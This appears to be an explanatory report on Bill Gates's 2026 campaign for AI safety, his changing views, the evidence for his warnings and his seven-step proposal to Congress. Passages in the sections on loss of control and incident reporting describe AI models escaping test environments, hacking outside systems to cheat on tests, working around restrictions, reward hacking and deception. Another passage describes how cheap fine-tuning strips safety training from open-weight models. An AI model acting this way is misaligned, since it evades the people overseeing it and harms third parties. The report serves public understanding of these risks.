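# Bill Gates's campaign for AI safety and his pressure on chief executives

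## What was reported in October 2026, and what has Gates done since?

Bill Gates co-founded Microsoft, led it as it came to dominate personal computing, and now chairs the Gates Foundation, one of the world's largest funders of global health. He left Microsoft's board in 2020 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Since August 2026 he has argued publicly that AI is advancing faster than governments and society can handle, and has called for laws to restrain it. In October the US news site Axios reported that he was also working privately, pressing business leaders in person and considering a major use of his own resources. Almost everything outsiders know about this private effort comes from that one article.

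The campaign is about AI safety, which is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Most of the dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build. Developers can run safety evaluations on these models to test whether they have dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, or behave dangerously. Ideally, developers do this before release. Testing before release is close to essential for an open-weight model, because anyone can download the trained parameters, alter the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

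A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company is not legally required to keep. According to Axios, the Trump administration prefers to police the industry through a voluntary safety pact. If Gates's private pressure on chief executives works at all, it will mostly produce voluntary commitments.

### The Axios report, claim by claim

On 15 October, Olson (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Gates was preparing to expand his AI safety work dramatically, that he was "personally leaning on business leaders", and that he was considering "a major deployment of his resources". Olson attributed all of this to "sources", without saying how many there were or how they knew it. The article later mentions "associates", "people Gates has spoken to" and "one person he consulted", so it seems likely that at least some of the sources are people Gates talked to while he was making up his mind. They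 would be well placed to describe his intentions, but less so to know what he has said privately to a chief executive.

In the article's best-known line, Gates told a person he consulted on AI safety, "I can reach CEOs on this better than you can." Olson reports the remark second-hand and does not name the person who heard it. Even if the quotation is exact, it is a claim about access and does not show whether Gates had called any chief executives when he said it. His associates saw the remark as a return to "OG" (original) form, meaning the combative Gates who built Microsoft.

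The remark is plausible because Gates had said something milder under his own name in an August interview. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he argued that he was uniquely positioned to work on AI, as a technologist and industry insider who no longer has to look after a company's profits. He avoided criticising Microsoft or any other company by name.

Olson also reported that Gates "conferred extensively" with AI executives, researchers and safety advocates while preparing his case for stronger regulation. According to the unnamed sources, he came away from these talks convinced that few problems he had lived through mattered more than keeping AI's dangers in check. The only participant Olson named is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Olson describes Amodei as someone Gates consulted, and the article does not name any chief executive whom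 Gates pressured. Amodei has since published his own proposals for restricting AI, which Gates has endorsed.

The article reports even less about money. Again citing unnamed sources, it reports only that Gates is "considering" providing it. Olson added, without citing a source, that Gates believes his contacts, technical credibility and wealth can do "an immense amount of good". The article doesn't give a sum or a recipient, or specify whether the money would come from the foundation or Gates's personal fortune.

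People Gates had spoken to used the phrase "comeback tour" for his advocacy as a whole, which they saw as an attempt to rebuild a legacy damaged by his past association with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Nothing in the article suggests that Gates uses the phrase himself, although Axios's one-line summary (Gates "is plotting a 'comeback tour' for AI safety") could give a hurried reader that impression. The phrase reflects other people's guess at his motives, though people who talk to him regularly may well be right.

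The article quotes Gates several times, but only from earlier essays and interviews, and none of the quotations concerns the plan. They come from his essays of 2023 and August 2026, an August interview with Axios, and a September conversation with Ezra Klein, a columnist and podcast host at the *New York Times*. Klein had asked whether AI needed any regulation beyond companies' ordinary concern for their reputations. Gates, as Olson quoted him, mocked the idea of leaving everything to the courts: "Say you kill 100 million people. You want to use a lawsuit?" The article contains no statement from Gates or his staff about pressing executives or spending money.

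### What the report leaves open

Olson did not say which executives Gates had pressed, what he had asked them to do, or whether any had agreed. "Business leaders" could mean the heads of companies that build frontier models, or the heads of banks, hospitals and retailers that buy them. The second group has a different kind of influence and would need a different request. Olson also named no organisation that would run the campaign and gave no timetable. Gates may not have settled some of these details, since Olson wrote that he "has yet to define the exact contours of his campaign".

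Other outlets picked the story up, which can make it look better supported than it is. Constantin (2026), in *Bill Gates plans a bigger AI safety push*, retold it two days later for the technology site The Next Web, carefully crediting the claims about the plan to Axios but adding no second source. No independent confirmation of the pressure on executives has surfaced.

Weak evidence suggests that the October story is broadly right. Axios has unusually good access to Gates, having interviewed him in August and had him on stage in December. Its coverage of the December event links back to the October story and records no complaint from him about it.

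*一财专访比尔·盖茨谈AI* (Qian, 2026), an interview for the Chinese business outlet Yicai from a month before the Axios report, quoted Gates as saying that he still gives Microsoft some advice, and reported that he would soon visit OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco for consultations. But he mentioned the visits while describing the Gates Foundation's good relations with those companies, and the foundation already has a joint project with OpenAI to bring AI into African health care, so foundation work could explain the trip. On this evidence, it is reasonable to think that Gates talks to the heads of AI companies, and quite likely that safety comes up. Only Axios's unnamed sources support the claim that he presses them, in the sense of asking for something they would rather not give.

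### The public record from August to December

What Gates has done in the open is much easier to establish:

- 26 August: Gates, in *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, warned that AI could become either a great equaliser or the worst source of injustice.
- 15 September: the Gates Foundation pledged at least $1 billion over two years for AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers, as Bishop (2026), in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*, reported.
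- 27 September: a broadcast interview aired in which Gates said self-regulation was not enough and called on Congress to legislate, according to Reuters' *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation* (2026).
- 29 September: the *New York Times* published his conversation with Klein.
- 15 October: Axios published its report on the private campaign.
- 3 December: Gates spoke at Axios's AI+ Summit in San Francisco.
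- 4 December: Gates, in *My open letter to Congress about AI*, proposed seven steps for the new Congress, beginning in January.

Gates was fairly quiet between the October report and the December summit. The one notable new item is his appearance on a CBS podcast, which the Chinese technology site TMTPost covered on 12 November. According to TMTPost's *盖茨再“吹哨”*, he said that AI was certainly more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and that over the past year models had crossed dangerous thresholds for which society and governments were not ready. Like his earlier warnings, this one came with no news of a campaign.

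The summit gave Gates a larger audience. Ina Fried of Axios interviewed him, and Bragg (2026) reported the conversation in *Bill Gates warns major cyberattacks could become a weekly reality*. The headline came from his forecast that "I would be stunned if there's any week in the next several years" without a significant cyber event in the news. "Cyber event" is broader than the headline's "cyberattacks" and could cover an unintentional outage. The forecast would also be hard to get wrong, because news outlets already report some serious breach or failure in most weeks and Gates, at least in the words Bragg quoted, set no threshold for "significant".

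Gates expects the world to rely on AI to watch for cyber threats and to protect critical infrastructure such as financial systems and electrical grids. He called it a misconception that such systems have an "off switch", because shutting them down could cut the power to hospitals or disable the country's cyber defences. This is a more mundane route to loss of control than the familiar one, in which a model resists its operators. People may still be able to turn the system off, but doing so would cause too much harm.

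In October Gates had seemed less worried about control. He told AFP that the risk of AI "getting out of control" was still years away, and that the immediate concern was "bad people" using existing systems without safeguards (*Bill Gates warns cyberattacks most imminent AI threat*, 2026). The two positions are compatible if the dependence builds up during those years, but that is an inference, and Gates does not make the link in either account. In both interviews he stressed cyber threats as the near-term danger.

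Gates also told the summit he hoped that a string of AI-related incidents would get the United States to "wake up". The remark sits oddly with his reported effort to win over chief executives one by one, and suggests that he does not expect persuasion to be enough. Bragg's account of the appearance mentions no meetings with executives, no money for safety work and no new organisation. Gates did discuss ways AI could help people, such as with paperwork and claiming government benefits.

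The letter to Congress followed the next morning. Fried (2026), in *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*, called it a rare request for specific domestic legislation from someone whose political work has largely concerned his foundation's causes. Gates also endorsed recent essays by Amodei and by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the leaders of OpenAI, that proposed AI restrictions and safety standards. The AI executives he has singled out in public are therefore people he was agreeing with. His private conversations may have helped lead them to those positions, but Fried does not suggest this, and both companies had their own reasons for adopting them.

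As for the "major deployment of his resources", no AI safety grant from Gates and no new organization to run the campaign have come to light in the seven weeks after the Axios report. The foundation's $1 billion pledge does not count towards it, because it came a month before the report and Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality*, described the foundation as less focused on funding safeguards than on spreading the technology's benefits. Gates's staff were also trying to arrange a meeting with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, for later in the year, according to The News International's *Bill Gates seeks Xi Jinping meeting to discuss AI risks* (2026), but no report has surfaced that it took place.

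Olson wrote in October that Gates had decided to go beyond essays and media interviews. Since then, his public efforts have been a podcast, a stage interview and an open letter, so the change so far is mostly that his demands have become more specific. A large gift or a new organisation would probably have left a public trace by now, but Gates may have made many phone calls to chief executives without the public knowing.

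## Why did Gates turn from optimism to alarm, and does the evidence support him?

In 2023 Gates thought society would learn to manage AI much as it had learned to manage cars and personal computers. In December 2026 he told Congress that the comparison with personal computers was "totally misleading". Most of the dangers he now warns about were already on his list in 2023. He has changed his mind about how soon they will arrive and whether past experience is any guide to them.

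The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports Gates best on cyberattacks and fairly well on loss of control. It is much less settled on biology, where he makes his most extreme claims. The measurable damage to jobs so far is small, as he accepts.

### What he believed in 2023

In his March 2023 post *The Age of AI has Begun*, Gates described the two technology demonstrations that had struck him as revolutionary. The first, in 1980, was of a graphical user interface, which replaced typed commands with windows and icons. The second came in 2022, after he challenged OpenAI to train a model that could pass an Advanced Placement biology exam, a college-level test for American high-school students. He expected this to take two or three years, but OpenAI did it in a few months, and its model got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right.

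Hetzner (2023), in *Bill Gates predicts A.I. will change the world more and faster*, reported that even then Gates thought AI would advance faster than personal computing had. But he was calm about where it would lead. He wrote that the possibility of AI running out of control was "no more urgent today" than it had been a few months earlier, and that an AI able to do everything a human brain can might be a decade or a century away. He expected AI to free people for work that software would never do, such as teaching, caring for patients and supporting the elderly. Prakash (2023), in *Bill Gates says the 'age of A.I. has begun'*, concluded that Gates didn't see AI as a threat to jobs.

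In May 2023 Gates told ABC that he was "scared" of AI falling into the wrong hands, as Fortune (2023) reported. He still opposed the six-month pause on advanced AI development that more than 1,000 technologists had called for.

Gates gave his reasons in July in *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, which took the common worries one at a time and argued that many had a precedent. When cars started to crash, governments brought in speed limits and safety standards instead of banning cars. He expected AI to affect work less dramatically than the Industrial Revolution but as much as the arrival of the PC, and noted that office workers had adapted to word processing. He mentioned bioterrorism only briefly, as an argument against a pause. Criminals and terrorists would keep working, he argued, so the people trying to stop them had to as well. *What Bill Gates Thinks About the Risks From AI*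 (Henshall, 2023) highlighted his view that the future was neither as grim nor as rosy as others thought.

In the July post, Gates wrote that he was discussing "today's purpose-built AIs" and leaving aside an AI that could learn any subject or task. One could therefore argue that his change of mind was consistent, because general systems arrived sooner than he expected and his reassurance never covered them. That reading is a little generous. He ended the post by arguing that people could manage AI's risks because "we have done it before", and few readers would have taken this to apply only to the chatbots of 2023.

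### How his tone changed

His view on jobs seems to have changed first. In September 2024, while discussing his new Netflix series, he said there was "no limit" to AI's effects on jobs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bill Gates compares regulating AI to moderating free speech and 'crazy stuff'* (2024).

By January 2026 Gates was an optimist "with footnotes", as he put it in his annual letter, which Pringle (2026) reprinted in *Read Bill Gates's 2026 annual letter in full*. He named two big AI challenges for the next decade, misuse by bad actors and disruption of the job market, and did not include loss of control. On misuse, he wrote that a group using open-source AI tools to design a biological weapon was now a greater risk than a natural pandemic. The comparison is striking because he had been warning about natural pandemics since 2015.

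The letter was still fairly balanced on jobs. Gates estimated that AI made software developers at least twice as efficient, but pointed out that cheaper code can increase demand for code, just as cheaper computing had enlarged the computing market. Seven months later, he could not believe that people in the industry were still relying on this kind of argument.

The August essay was much darker. According to Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*, its main warnings were that many jobs will disappear forever, that criminals will gain new ways to commit crimes, from fraud to bioterrorism, and that AI companions could stunt children's development. Gates told Axios, in *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, that on the current course there was "a very high chance of a net negative outcome".

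He had also changed his mind about slowing down. He wrote in the essay that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI advances globally, although he did not expect to see one. He had previously objected that criminals would ignore a pause, which is presumably why he insists that the plan be credible and global. In December he told Congress that he had always wanted technology to move "as fast as possible", but that with AI his feelings "are different" (Stan, 2026, *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people*).

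### The reasons he gives

Gates explained his timing in a *New York Times* interview, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026). He said that recent progress had far exceeded his expectations and that companies had ignored milestones they once said would call for more caution.

Gates was shaken by AI's progress in programming, the subject he knows best. He had described two shocking demonstrations in his 2023 post, and he now added a third moment of shock, when he looked closely at Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. He found it "in a meaningful sense better than I am". Gates was 70 and had not written software for a living in decades, so the comparison is less impressive than it sounds. But he can judge the quality of the work, and by late 2026 few people in the industry would disagree with him about programming.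 It is less clear what he can conclude from programming about other kinds of work.

The milestones are harder to pin down. Gates listed five of them for the Seattle technology site GeekWire in August. People in AI, he said, used to describe these as points where the industry would stop and think:

- AI makes it easier to build a biological weapon.
- AI makes it easier to launch a cyberattack.
- People become emotionally dependent on machines.
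- AI wipes out large numbers of jobs.
- People lose control of the technology.

"We're in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds," he said. A month later, he told Ezra Klein that AI had crossed the thresholds for biology and cyberattacks early in the year (Constantin, 2026, *'The most dangerous thing'*).

His complaint about the companies is partly fair. The leading developers' written safety policies set thresholds for biology, cyberattacks and loss of control, but crossing them mostly triggers stronger safeguards. The policies generally don't commit the companies to stop and think when AI eliminates jobs. Gates seems to be drawing on years of conversation within the industry as much as on any document.

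He also told the *Times* that companies were "just full speed ahead", which was an exaggeration. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'A billion deaths'*, noted that Anthropic had restricted access to its Mythos model in April because the model could launch cyberattacks. By late September OpenAI had paused training twice in less than three months, and Anthropic had temporarily halted training of some unreleased models after one of its models took unauthorised actions in a test. But Anthropic halted training only after that incident, and Gates was asking for caution beforehand.

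Gates relied partly on other people's judgment about loss of control. He told GeekWire about a podcast interview with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research. Greenblatt had said that developers understand less of what happens inside AI systems as the systems become more capable, and that sufficiently advanced models could work against their creators. Gates's talks with executives, whom he describes as privately worried, probably added to his concern.

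### Is AI like the personal computer?

Gates's argument about jobs depends on AI being unlike earlier technologies. Past machines destroyed some jobs and created others, and the new jobs needed human thinking. If AI can do the thinking, it can also do many of the new jobs. Axios reported his prediction that without intervention there will be "far fewer" new jobs than today's total employment. Gates also told the *Times* that AI will spread across the whole economy, which leaves little room for one industry to absorb people who lose jobs in another. Displaced farm workers could once move to factories because machines had not taken over both kinds of work at the same time.

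He also expects the change to be fast. Earlier transitions took generations, so a declining trade could shrink as its workers retired. Gates thinks this one will take years, partly because people can use AI on the phones and computers they already own, whereas the PC revolution depended on businesses buying PCs first. In the December letter he wrote that AI would soon be substantially better than people at most tasks, with "no limit to how much better it can become".

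The point about equipment does not apply to robots, and half of Gates's forecast depends on them. According to Pringle, Gates expects desk jobs such as customer support, software engineering and paralegal work to go first, and thinks construction and hospitality will probably shift to robots by the end of the decade. That would require companies to build, sell and maintain a very large number of robots in about three years.

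Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan made the best recent case against Gates's timetable in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They are harder to dismiss than most sceptics because they share many of his beliefs about the technology. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they argue that how fast AI affects the world will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do.

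Narayanan and Kapoor gave the historical basis for this view in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Electric motors did little for factory productivity for decades, until owners redesigned their buildings, production lines and management around them. This answers Gates's point about equipment fairly directly, because owners could buy motors long before they knew how to use them well. Similarly, a hospital with an excellent diagnostic model still has to decide who checks the model's advice, who is liable for its mistakes and what the doctors should now do with their time.

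Kapoor and his co-authors also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if someone can easily check the answer, as in much of programming, where a program either passes its tests or fails them. Claude Code, which played a large part in changing Gates's mind, is therefore a poor basis for predicting what AI will do to law or medicine.

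The three researchers probably have the stronger argument about jobs for the next few years. Over a longer period, the two sides disagree less than Gates's language suggests. In an October interview with the podcast *Decoder*, he described a turbulent transition lasting 20 years, according to Huxiu's *比尔·盖茨：AI是有史以来最危险的技术，未来20年将是人类最动荡的转型期* (2026). Twenty years is fast compared with electrification, but it is long enough for many institutions to adapt.

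Slow institutions are a reason to worry less about AI's effect on jobs but more about its misuse in attacks. A bank has to retrain its staff, satisfy its regulators and rewrite its contracts before AI changes how it works. Somebody who wants to break into the bank can skip all of that, while the bank's defences depend on the same slow procedures as the rest of its business. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan seem aware of this problem, since they urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

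### Biological weapons

The best-known number in Gates's campaign comes from a television interview. NBC released excerpts before the September broadcast of *Meet the Press*, and Scribner (2026) reported them in *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"*. Gates said AI was powerful enough to drive events that "cause a billion deaths", about one in eight people alive, though he added that it was "pretty hard to get to 100%". Scribner mentions no study or calculation behind the figure.

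His numbers vary widely. In the conversation with Klein, published two days after the broadcast, he spoke of "hundreds of millions" of deaths and used 100 million in his remark about lawsuits. All three figures seem best read as ways of describing an enormous catastrophe rather than as estimates.

More importantly, Osmonbekov quoted Gates as telling Klein that AI's ability to help a bioterrorist kill on this scale "exists today". Gates also said that small groups could now use AI to make a pathogen "worse than smallpox", which used to take the resources of a state.

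Researchers have tested the narrower question of whether AI helps people with little training to do biology, and on computer-based problems it clearly does. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use AI models were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet. The researchers had scores from experts using the internet for four of the sets, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

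Anthropic found a smaller effect in a 2025 trial described in its system card for Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model without its safeguards scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. The groups were small, and the company concluded that it could not rule out the need for stricter protections.

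Hong and colleagues, however, tested laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The tasks together modelled the work of producing a virus from genetic material. One group had AI models and the internet, and the other had only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

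AI may still have helped participants in the trial. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, including 69% against 55% in growing cells, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes both a slight handicap and a substantial benefit.

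Neither result settles Gates's claim. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and he says the threshold was crossed in early 2026. It also tested novices, while his remark about small groups would apply to a few trained biologists, who might get much more out of a good model. The public evidence supports the more modest claim that AI gives people with bad intentions much better knowledge and perhaps somewhat better practical skill. It does not show that AI can already guide a bioterrorist through all the practical steps to mass death. But given how many people an engineered pandemic might kill, the more modest claim could be enough to justify mandatory testing.

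### Cyberattacks

The evidence supports Gates more strongly on this point. By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) on the technology site Clubic. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers have exploited about 1.4% of the recorded vulnerabilities, roughly the same share as before.

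The steady share is only partly reassuring, because the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled along with the total. At 1.4%, attackers would exploit 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 the year before.

On the other hand, a count of recorded flaws mostly measures defenders' work, because attackers have little reason to report what they find. In July 2023 Gates expected AI to speed up the search for flaws on both sides, and hoped that security teams would find and fix them before criminals did. Finding flaws has gone well, but fixing them is slower. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026).

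These figures support Gates's claim that AI has become very good at finding ways into computer systems, but they do not measure the attacks he describes most vividly, such as shutting down an electricity network or scrambling people's bank accounts. He is extrapolating to those attacks, which is reasonable given the growing backlog of unrepaired flaws.

### Loss of control

Gates's public statements on losing control of AI have been uneven. In August he told GeekWire that he used to see it as a problem for "many years from now" and was no longer convinced of that. He told Axios that AI control was among the risks "flashing either yellow or red". In September he seemed to step back, saying on NBC, "There is not a current risk of these AIs getting completely out of control," as Tilo (2026) reported in *Bill Gates calls for government safeguards on AI development*. He added that the urgent problem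 was "bad people using AI, not the AI going off on its own".

The September remark looks genuine. Tilo quoted it directly from the interview, Osmonbekov described the same ranking of risks, and Gates repeated that ranking to AFP in October. But it is less of a retreat than it first appears. The word "completely" does not rule out partial failures, and a danger can be closer than he once thought without being the most urgent one.

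His later statements fit this reading. In the *Decoder* interview, according to Huxiu, he described a flaw in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score. If the designers leave a rule out of the scoring, the model may break it to score better. It may also learn to deceive people or try to leave its test environment. In December he warned that the world would come to depend on AI too heavily to switch it off, and he told Congress that researchers were getting better at making models improve themselves. He appears to think that misuse is the danger for now and that loss of control is getting closer, though he has never put the two on one timeline.

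A flaw very like the one he described had already caused an incident at OpenAI. In July the company disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a controlled test environment, according to Pringle's report on the August essay. Without being told to, the models then hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said that the models had gone to extreme lengths to achieve a narrow testing goal.

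Anthropic reported a milder set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). During tests and internal work, its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

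In these incidents the developers failed to direct their models reliably, but they could still stop them. The incidents are good evidence that partial, temporary failures happen, but only weak evidence that a lasting one is near. The evaluation group METR agreed in October that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Those capabilities keep growing, so this conclusion is not very reassuring.

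Gates thinks the ranking of the two dangers matters little in practice, since the same monitoring would catch both criminals using AI and an AI that starts something harmful by itself. He is only partly right. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during testing and internal use, so monitoring only customers would have missed them.

### Jobs

The labour market gives Gates the least support so far. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) put US unemployment at 4.0% in November 2026, low by historical standards. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reported that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. US employers normally lay off or discharge well over a million people a month. Goldman also estimated that construction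 jobs tied to data centres were 319,000 above trend, so AI may have added jobs on balance so far.

The layoff count is a rough measure that could be too high or too low. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because this sounds better to investors than weak sales. Another may cut jobs because of AI without saying so. More importantly, the count leaves out people whom companies never hired. Gates worries especially about young people and entry-level work, where damage would appear as slow hiring well before it led to layoffs. Hiring did stall in November and payrolls shrank by 6,000, but higher interest rates, weak demand or uncertainty can have the same effect, and one month's figures are not enough to distinguish these causes from AI.

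In the December letter, Gates called the impact so far relatively small but argued that if Congress waits until it is much larger, "it will be too late", as Marsano (2026) reported in *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan*. Press summaries can make him sound more extreme. Axios's summary line for Fried's article reports him as saying that the US must prepare for "Depression-scale job losses". In the passage that Marsano described, Gates mentioned the Great Depression as a time when the federal government put millions of people to work, and he also mentioned its help for veterans after the Second World War and its spending during Covid.

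Low unemployment today therefore neither refutes nor supports him. His case on jobs depends almost entirely on whether AI can do the new work as well as the old, and on how quickly employers reorganise around it. Programming, the work that changed Gates's mind, should provide the earliest test because AI is already good at it. If cheaper code keeps creating enough demand to employ most programmers, as he thought possible in January, his forecast for everyone else will look much too gloomy.

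## What does he want governments to do?

Gates gave his fullest answer in the open letter of 4 December, where he asked the incoming Congress to take seven steps in its first 100 days, starting in January 2027. He proposed some of his bigger ideas, including an international AI organisation and a tax on AI use, in the August essay and has not yet worked them out in detail.

His safety rules are moderate for someone who thinks AI could help kill hundreds of millions of people. Companies would have to show the government their safety evaluations before releasing their most advanced models, and regulators could restrict those models. OpenAI had asked Congress for much the same thing three months earlier. The rule most likely to meet opposition is a ban on releasing very powerful models in a form that lets users remove the safeguards, because it could end open-weight releases of the most advanced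 models.

### Steps one to four: using AI, coordinating policy and preparing for job losses

Gates starts by asking Congress to use AI in its own work. According to The News International's *Bill Gates sets out seven priorities for AI policy in US* (2026), he wants congressional offices to use it to summarise bills, compare versions of them, analyse budgets and help constituents with federal benefits. He hopes that lawmakers who use the tools will also understand them better when they regulate them. Using chatbots this way will probably help lawmakers understand chatbots, but it won't teach them much about whether a model could help someone design a virus.

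Second, Gates wants governments to fund AI pilots in public services, which agencies could launch within 6 to 12 months. The pilots would replace old government software and simplify benefit applications. People who want help from a human would still get it. Times of Oman's *'The stakes could not be higher'* (2026) adds that Gates wants each pilot to be carefully evaluated.

Gates's safety agenda opens with two ways of using more AI. This is a little odd, but he still believes in the technology's benefits, and these are the easiest items for both parties to support.

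Third, he wants one executive-branch body with the authority to direct AI policy across federal agencies. In *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates*, a long extract from the August essay in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, Gates (2026) argued that a labour department may understand the job market but miss the security risks, and that a business regulator may understand market power but miss AI's effects on children. He compared the task with the reorganisation of the US government after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That reorganisation served only one function, national security, and he expects AI to demand much more.

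The fourth step, on jobs, asks for better tracking of the labour market, immediate funding for retraining, and tax rules that favour employing people over automating their work. Marsano reported that Gates also wants lawmakers to identify work that should stay with humans.

### Step five: rules for the most powerful models

*Bill Gates urges Congress to regulate AI now* (Fried, 2026) describes most of the fifth step. Before releasing one of its most advanced models, a company would have to share its safety evaluations with the government, covering biological risks, cyber risks and loss of control. Federal regulators would get the power to enforce restrictions. Companies would also have to report serious incidents in a standard way, and could not release sufficiently powerful models in forms that let people remove the safeguards.

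If the law only required companies to share their evaluations, a company could send the government an alarming result and still release the model. The value of this step therefore depends on whether regulators can use the enforcement power to delay a release, and what result would justify a delay. Gates seems to want companies to have to pass an evaluation, not just share it. He told the *New York Times* in August, in an interview that the Australian news site The Nightly also ran, that he would happily debate anyone who opposed mandatory reviews of AI systems that could help someone create new molecules and start a pandemic. A review goes further than sharing results because someone outside the company reaches a judgment.

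The industry's own request was at least as strong on paper as Gates's. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted mandatory testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates", which are checks a model must pass before the company deploys it. This makes Gates's step easier to pass, but also suggests he is not yet asking the leading companies for much they would refuse. They might prefer a federal law they helped write to stricter state laws.

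Safety groups want more. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organisations asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. They also want Congress to leave states free to go further. The audits matter because a company that tests its own model chooses which tests to run, how hard to push the model and when to stop. A regulator who sees only the final report can't easily tell whether the model is safe or the testing was inadequate.

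The timing leaves a bigger gap, because a duty that begins shortly before public release would have come too late for the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which happened during testing and internal use. This matters more for loss of control than for misuse, since a criminal normally has to wait for the release, while a model can cause trouble as soon as its developers start using it. In its letter, the coalition asks for more scrutiny before deployment inside the company as well as outside. Congress could fix Gates's version fairly easily by making the duty begin at first internal use.

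It also matters who receives the evaluations. The obvious candidate is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), an independent division of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI officials had recently received requests to report informally to a White House office. The account relies on unnamed sources, but it points to a tension within Gates's third step, which calls for both a strong central body in the executive branch and independent safety benchmarks. An administration that controls the central body could pressure the people responsible for the benchmarks to approve a favoured company's model without proper scrutiny or to delay a rival's.

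Incident reporting has the clearest recent justification. In early September, Irwin (2026) wrote in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that OpenAI agents had hacked a German website in May and turned it into a message board for one another. According to a Reuters report she quoted, OpenAI officials had known for weeks and "kept it under wraps". Prompt reporting could have warned other developers running similar agents.

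A reporting law could still fail if it punished companies for admitting mistakes. Aviation offers a useful model. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots and controllers report their own mistakes, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. AI companies have more to lose from bad publicity than an individual pilot does, so a law would probably work best if it protected companies that report promptly and heavily fined those that conceal their mistakes.

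### What the ban on removable safeguards would mean

A company that runs a model on its own servers mainly guards against misuse by training the model to refuse dangerous requests and by running separate filters on what goes in and comes out. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the filters and train the refusals away. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), by Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish, describes retraining the largest version of Meta's model with less than $200 and a single graphics processor. Afterwards, the model refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two standard tests.

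Gates's rule would therefore come close to banning open weights for any model above the threshold. The ban might not be complete, because developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text relevant to biological threats out of the training data. Their models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, but could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. The method also looks less promising for cyberattacks, since finding a flaw to fix it takes the same skill as finding one to exploit it. Gates conceded in *Guest essay*, an abridged reprint of his August essay, that nobody had managed to separate the two.

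The best argument for the rule is that an open release is permanent. If OpenAI finds that a customer is using its model to plan an attack, it can close the account, improve its filters or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model usually won't find out, and couldn't do any of these things if it did. Evaluations also sometimes miss dangers, and a company can correct the mistake after release only if the model is closed. Regulators should therefore demand better evidence before an open release than before a closed one, even if the two models are identical.

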